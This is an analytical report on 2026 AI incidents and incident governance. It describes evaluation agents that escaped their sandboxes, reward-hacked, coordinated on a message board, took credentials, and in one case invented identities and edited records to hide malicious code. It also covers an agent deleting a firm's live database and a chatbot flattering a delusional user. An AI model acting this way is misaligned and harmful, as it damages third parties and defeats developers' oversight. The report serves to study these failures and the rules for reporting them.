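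In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck went online anyway and left one another messages on an internal service. From 10 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and by 19 July they had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

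Hugging Face suffered the most harm. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

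Early accounts, including Fortune's, said that the models were trying to steal the test answers. OpenAI's later investigation found that most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. After reading public documents about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way, so many of them kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days of intrusion did not improve their scores.

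The agents also influenced one another. One noted in its written reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

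OpenAI named four patterns behind the breach: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Before the breach, none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

The company also blamed its own safeguards. It had not applied the protections it uses for customers or turned on the system that monitors models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

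An earlier sign came in late May, when one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several such warnings. The form of the attack was new, but much of what led to it, including reward hacking and agents getting online, had been seen before.

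#### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on 30 July, and the company added a fourth in September. In each, a Claude model had to find a flag inside a fictional organisation's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

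One model, Opus 4.7, could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. It identified the company as real but continued.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

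The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had identified the company as real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer and users want, including by respecting limits they haven't stated. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took these statements at face value. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

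In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this interpretation. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The internal research model's decision to stop seemed to be partly luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

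Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had both contributed. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The company had reported milder forms of both in its system cards, but it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its bounds and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

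The cause of this reasoning is less clear. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

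#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed its own case on 4 August. It had asked agents to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The developers' filters against hacking were off, as was usual in such tests.

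According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents targeted real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to people outside the project. It left notes offering to collaborate with other agents, and some of those agents later used the accounts it had left. Of the 19 actions AISI listed, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

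The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, although it admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI also criticised its own decisions. It had not monitored the tests in real time, and it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible without going out of bounds, but that cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs where the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

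The edited activity matters because Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four cases and took that as one reason to think the misconduct was narrow. Its September assessment did not cover the British tests.

#### PocketOS

At PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, an AI agent caused harm during normal use rather than in a hacking test. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system where programmers can try things safely. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage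 volume, which held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no records. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings, starting from a three-month-old backup and using payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered all of it.

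Crane blamed Cursor, whose safety rules had failed, and Railway, whose system deleted live data without asking for confirmation and kept backups in the same place. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent had used an access token (a kind of password for programs) with the widest possible permissions. Crane said that every Railway token had these permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process made it easy to create one with more access than the work required. Railway now delays such deletions for 48 hours so that customers can undo them. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* asked why PocketOS had kept the token with its code.

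When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession. It may be accurate, but a language model can write a plausible account of its conduct even when the real cause was different. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it inferred its models' beliefs from their statements about those beliefs. If the agent did guess, the case combines an ordinary error about the deletion's scope with a harmful route, since the agent chose a drastic, irreversible fix that nobody had asked for.

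### The dispute over "rogue"

The BBC's headline about the Hugging Face breach said that OpenAI's AI "went rogue", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Fortune also used the word "rogue", which suggests that the system abandoned its instructions to pursue its own goals. One objection is that calling the AI rogue excuses bad engineering, when the developer is to blame in the same way that a zoo is to blame for leaving a cage open.

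The objection has a lot of support. All the hacking tests ran with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's also ran in a faulty environment. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the conditions of the British tests did not reflect ordinary use, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The prompts invited an attack on something, and Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that a model pursued any goal beyond its assigned exercise. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

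Some engineers say much the same about coding agents. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that when an agent wipes a database, the tools that allowed it are at fault. The article appeared on the blog of Prisma, which makes database tools and so has an interest in that diagnosis. Still, Railway's 48-hour delay suggests that a simple change to a tool can make such a mistake much less damaging.

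The reply is that bad engineering explains why the systems were able to do harm, but not why they did it. If the set-up were the whole cause, agents in the same set-up should have behaved alike. Yet some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to join in, and most of the British runs went as planned. Anthropic's reruns are better evidence. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on. In August Anthropic described its incidents as both a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment, and OpenAI blamed both its models' behaviour and its missing safeguards.

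Not every system stuck to its assigned goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and began to collect access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The agents drifted into this behaviour through their exercises, so it was far from rebellion, but it did go somewhat beyond their assigned tasks.

The PocketOS incident is evidence that such behaviour isn't confined to artificial tests. The agent was a commercial product doing routine work, with written rules against destructive actions. Better safeguards won't always make up for a model's faults. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably have blocked the behaviour in its cases. But it also found that a separate monitor, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything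 as simulated.

"Rogue" is therefore a poor description of these systems' aims, though a fairer one of their behaviour. Someone can reject the word and still take the Hugging Face breach seriously. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the breach implies.

Even if the objection were entirely right, it would not count against governance. Premise 3 gives us reason to expect that a company will run a dangerous test carelessly and harm strangers. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they could hardly have protected themselves or asked for compensation. The objection does affect which rules to choose. If engineering is the main problem, regulators should start with standards for isolating and monitoring tests, which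 they can write now and check fairly easily. If the models' dispositions are also at fault, such standards will reduce the damage, but the same behaviour can still appear wherever models are not isolated, so someone has to test for it. Those tests are much harder to design. Anthropic says that building evaluations that reliably represent a model's behaviour in use is still an open research problem.

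### A chatbot and a delusion

Unintended harm can also arise from conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a man who lives alone comes to believe his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. He tells a chatbot, which agrees that the pattern is striking and asks what the messages say. He talks to it every night for several weeks. He stops taking his medication, and one evening he forces his way into the neighbours' house.

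He did not use the chatbot to hurt anyone, so this is not misuse. The chatbot's agreement with something false also does not look like an ordinary error, because its errors always supported him, and ordinary errors should sometimes contradict him too.

The pattern fits a harmful route better. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. If this chatbot learned to agree because agreement scored well, its training measured approval but left out the limit that nobody should encourage a sick man's delusion. The chatbot did not have to break into anything. The developer may also have known that its chatbots tended to flatter people but tested them only on short exchanges. In that case, the harm was also foreseen but not tested for.

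The remedy depends on the diagnosis. More accurate answers about radios would not have helped him much. Changing what the training rewards might have helped, as might a rule that the chatbot should stop playing along and direct him to a person who could help. On these facts, the case is best described as a harmful route that the developer should have tested for. To confirm this, an investigator would need to know what the developer rewarded in training and whether it had ever tested a conversation that lasted weeks.

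## What counts as an incident, and what the counts show

A public database of AI incidents could well include the case of the man who forced his way into his neighbours' house after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but the chatbot's developer would probably not have to report it under any American state law on AI incidents.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident involves actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. At PocketOS, the access token that could delete live data was a hazard from the day someone stored it with the code, and the deletion was an incident. In the British government's tests, an agent's attempt to submit malicious code was a near miss because the maintainer refused the code.

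Public databases define incidents differently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm. It counts harm to health, property, communities or the environment, as well as disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers sudden events that become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or could cause harm.

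These definitions affect what each collection can show. AIID accepts allegations, so an entry is a reason to look into a case but does not establish that AI caused the harm. The OECD's definition leaves out near misses such as the British one. AIAAIC's definition suits a car crash better than a benefits program that underpays people for years, and it excludes any harm the victim keeps private. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries record near misses systematically, but that no widely used system does this for AI.

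### The legal definitions

Legal definitions are narrower, and a company that ignores them can face a fine. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
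3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

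New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. All three laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

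- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the definition, and there is no threshold in euros, so it is much easier to meet than California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) finds many of the terms vague or undefined. The definition also has no equivalent of California's fourth category, which can apply before anyone is harmed.

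The deadlines differ too. Those in *Article 73* of the Act apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI in some medical devices. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A code of practice sets more specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

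| Law | Usual deadline | Special deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours, as in California |
| Illinois | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | 24 hours, as in California |
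| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Under the code of practice, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face breach. The Illinois and New York laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so California's was the only one of the three in force that summer.

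### Four events under five definitions

Suppose four things happen in the same month. During a test, an AI agent breaks into an outside company and takes some passwords and a little data, but nobody is hurt. A coding agent deletes a small firm's bookings. A man uses a face-swapping program to make a sexual video of his former girlfriend and sends it to her colleagues. A teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the family believes the chatbot encouraged it.

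| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test intrusion | Yes | Probably, as harm to property or a breach of rights | Yes, once public | Probably not | Arguably not |
| Deleted database | Yes | Yes, as harm to property | Yes, once public | No | Only if the harm is serious |
| Deepfake | Yes | Yes, as a breach of rights or harm to health | Only if it becomes public | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights law |
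| Death after chatbot use | Yes, even if the link is only alleged | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, once public | Probably not | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |

The state laws probably cover none of the four cases. The death would qualify only if it resulted from "loss of control" of a frontier model, a term that California's law does not define. A chatbot that gives bad advice is arguably still under control if it talks the way its training encouraged. The deepfake does not qualify because a small face-swapping program is far below the computing threshold.

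Even when an event meets the European definition, the developer may not have to report it, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The deepfake may not meet the definition, because the face-swapping program did what its user wanted and so did not malfunction. Lawyers could dispute whether deliberate misuse is an "incident" of the system. The OECD definition avoids this problem by including harm from an AI system's use.

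### Why the July intrusions may not count

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face breach with each part of the American definition. Nobody was injured and the losses were limited, which rules out every category except deception.

The deception category has three conditions. First, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may qualify, but they may instead have been using every available means to complete the task. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This is probably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. Third, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest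 condition to meet, because one intrusion with modest losses is far less severe than mass casualties. They add that a developer may be unable to settle such questions without the information that a report is supposed to produce.

The British tests involved clearer deception, since an agent invented identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But it was deceiving a software project's maintainer, and the definition covers only deception of the model's own developer. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no such breakout had clearly met the American standard by the end of November.

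Fischer and Presta note that the European definition arguably also misses the Hugging Face breach, since it caused no death, serious property damage or other listed harm. The European Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The breach may also fall outside the duties for general-purpose models. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the main model behind the breach. OpenAI reported the breach anyway to the EU's AI Office, which opened an investigation.

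### How the databases fill up

On 13 October 2025, AIID contained 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public send in reports, and a leaderboard encourages them to submit more. AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for accounts of harm.

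All three therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, and they over-represent spectacular events relative to small ones. By early 2025, AIID had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, with 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. By September 2025, it had 296 deepfake incidents with 1,114 reports, or about 3.8 each. Counting reports would make deepfake incidents seem about twice as common as self-driving car incidents, while counting incidents makes them about four times as common. The incident count still omits victims who told no one.

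The AIID also influences news coverage. In 2026 one of its blog posts described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study".

Companies know about events that journalists do not, but often decide for themselves when to disclose them. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Companies' automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

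Incident counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 people, a database could record one faulty model or 10,000 harmful conversations. Two databases could therefore describe the same facts accurately but have counts that differ by a factor of thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list what to count as one incident as an open problem.

The most serious gap is the lack of any count of total use. The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three things:

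recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of those events that someone records

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, and the database recorded the same share of harmful events, each use became a third less likely to do harm. If use stayed the same but the share of harmful events reported in the news doubled, the risk did not change. Readers cannot tell from the database alone whether one of these things happened or AI became twice as dangerous.

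### One in 69 million, or four in five

Incident rates depend on whether repeated attacks on the same target count once or several times. In July, Anthropic searched for intrusions in 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found intrusions in six runs but counted three incidents, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four of the runs. That is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs.

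The review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate had fallen almost 3,000-fold, although the models' behaviour had not changed. The rate fell because the larger pool included many records unrelated to hacking tests, such as training exercises.

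Neither figure is the chance that a model will attack a real company when it has the opportunity. To estimate that, we would need to count only the runs in which the model had an open connection and a reason to look outside the exercise. Anthropic's simulated version of the test comes closer, since the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of those runs. That rate and the figure of one in 69 million are both accurate, but they measure different things, so someone could quote the first to alarm the public or the second to reassure it.

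Any count of incidents also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. According to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and almost no other developer could search on this scale. A company that searches thoroughly may therefore look worse than one that never checks.

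### Reading incidents like disease data

Health officials have long had to act on case numbers that are late, incomplete and affected by press attention. Abraham and colleagues propose treating AI incidents in the same way. They correct the counts for delays in reporting, for the amount of use and, where necessary, for media interest. They then place each kind of harm in one of six phases:

1. no evidenced occurrence
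2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion, with no effective controls
4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning that the harm has settled at a high level
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

Different phases call for different policies. A rare harm might need only early-warning monitoring, while an endemic one might justify compulsory reporting and audits.

Self-driving cars provide an unusually good test of press-based incident counts, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its cars' total mileage each year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID's monthly count had little relationship to the official one. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and shifting the dates by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match. The phases assigned from the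 two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

Some of this mismatch may arise because AIID includes Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising, and some crashes outside California. Abraham and colleagues also found that incidents per million miles fell between late 2020 and late 2024 while the raw count stayed flat. They conclude that growth in driving explains the number of incidents better than worsening safety does. But the fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

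Because the statistics performed so poorly alone, Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to decide the phases, with the corrected counts as one input. To show that this could work, they read AIID's reports on self-driving cars and picked out three turning points, including the company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its departure in 2023. Two of the three matched important shifts in the data. This is a fairly easy test, because people who know the industry already know its history, and no independent panel took part. Their reasoning also assumes that profit-seeking companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, but Uber's engineers had switched off an emergency brake.

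Deepfakes are harder, because nobody counts how often people make them. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After they corrected for this and for media interest, the level of risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The result held when they varied their assumptions. Stars measure programmers' interest in the tools, not the number of fakes, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools.

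Choosing a phase also required judgement. Under the full six-phase method, deepfakes since 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues preferred "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. Deepfakes are a lasting problem under either label, but the labels have opposite implications for whether existing controls work.

### What the counts can support

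Incident databases are most useful for premise 1, that AI systems can do serious harm. An entry can show that a kind of harm occurs, and several independent entries can show that it was not a one-off. The databases help less with premise 2, because incident counts can't give a rate without a measure of use, or establish a trend without corrections for growth in use, late reports and changing press attention. A rise in AIID entries is therefore poor evidence either way about whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

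California's rules for self-driving cars show that a government can get much better data by making companies report both collisions and miles. The new state laws on frontier models require companies to report incidents, but not how much people used the model. Each report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and officials will produce only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the definition is so narrow, California's first total could be zero, even though AI models broke into several companies in 2026.

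## Which incidents lead to rules

California's first count of critical safety incidents will come too late to have influenced the rules made in 2026. Governments that year responded to individual events that made the news. The evidence that an event caused a rule consists of dates, official letters, and accounts of who persuaded whom.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and opens a short period in which policy can change. The idea helps explain why years of expert warnings about a risk can produce no law. In normal times, politicians gain little by acting, and a company or a rival ministry can block a proposal fairly easily. After a disaster, voters want to know what the government is doing, and blocking a proposal looks irresponsible. As news coverage fades, opponents can again block proposals more easily.

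In a 2026 study, the London think tank Chatham House compared three past crises to find out when such openings lead to lasting rules.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the most rules. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to act, and every major economy was in trouble at once. The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and international regulators agreed on the Basel III rules about how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision. Chatham House concedes that people still dispute how successful the response was, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

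WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, putting a new but technically respected agency in charge. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

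COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, with more than 7 million deaths by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. The Pandemic Agreement that its members later adopted leaves critical commitments vague or non-binding.

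From these cases Chatham House drew four conditions that make lasting rules more likely:

- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- The harm falls on all the major powers alike, so that none can blame another or profit from it.
- The crisis is in a field whose experts people already trust.
- Institutions able to coordinate a response already exist.

Because of the last condition, people who want rules should write them before a crisis. Chatham House gives the example of a US-led proposal to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals used in refrigeration. The text was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016.

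Three crises are too few to test four conditions. The financial crisis met all four and COVID-19 met almost none, so comparing them does not show which conditions mattered. Chatham House also focuses mainly on binding international agreements, which probably require shared harm among the major powers. A state attorney general can act without it. For national rules, a clear problem and an office that already has the power to respond should matter more.

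### What accidents teach

In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) describes another way that accidents lead to rules, through information more than attention. Engineers cannot foresee every way a complex technology will fail, and companies keep much of what they know as trade secrets. An investigation after an accident can uncover both the unforeseen failures and what companies kept secret, and regulators can use these findings to write better rules.

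Some of Lupo's examples are single disasters. In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy exposed residents to record levels of a toxic dioxin and helped bring about the European directive on dangerous substances named after the town. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its Department of Energy, which also had an interest in production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Operators now had to submit a safety case, a document in which they used risk analysis to argue that their installation was safe.

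Road safety regulation changed without a single defining crash. By 1966, about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Until then, the usual approach had been to prevent collisions through better roads, driver education and traffic law. From the late 1960s, regulators accepted that some collisions were inevitable and shifted much of the responsibility from drivers to manufacturers, who were expected to build cars that protected the people inside, with seat belts and later airbags.

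Aviation regulators took even longer to act. Investigators found that poor communication in English had contributed to several crashes, and in 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, introduced a programme of language tests for pilots and air traffic controllers. The programme drew on seven accidents between 1976 and 2001, which killed 1,460 people. Member states had until March 2011 to comply.

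In Lupo's history, a shocking event can produce a rule within months, but investigators may need many accidents over many years to work out what the rule should require. Lupo chose industries in which accidents led to regulation, so the history shows how this happens but not how often.

AI has been poorly placed to develop rules through the slower process of analysing incidents. Lupo examined 108 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. None provided for a structured system to analyse incidents, and only three mentioned incident investigation as a way to gather data.

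### Mythos, the June order and the export controls

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a plan for AI legislation which, according to GZERO Media (2026), aimed to give American companies largely free rein so that they could stay ahead of China. Eighteen days later, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

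Anthropic announced an ability that had not yet harmed anyone. The announcement disclosed a hazard and was not an incident under most of the definitions that incident databases use.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to warn them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). By early May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the administration had reversed course and was considering oversight of advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves new medicines.

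The resulting executive order nearly failed. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

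Trump signed a milder version of the executive order on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Under one clause, the section on new models cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

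Ten days later, the same government's Commerce Department told one company, Anthropic, that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a publicly released version with stronger safeguards. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

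According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to an American company that had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

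The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention any model or event, only new national security considerations that come with advanced AI. The evidence that Mythos prompted it therefore comes from the sequence of events and from people who followed the negotiations. The sequence is persuasive because the administration had set out the opposite policy less than three weeks before the announcement, and Bessent, who called the bankers' meeting, later helped shape the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) disagree about how much policy changed, but both trace the order to Mythos.

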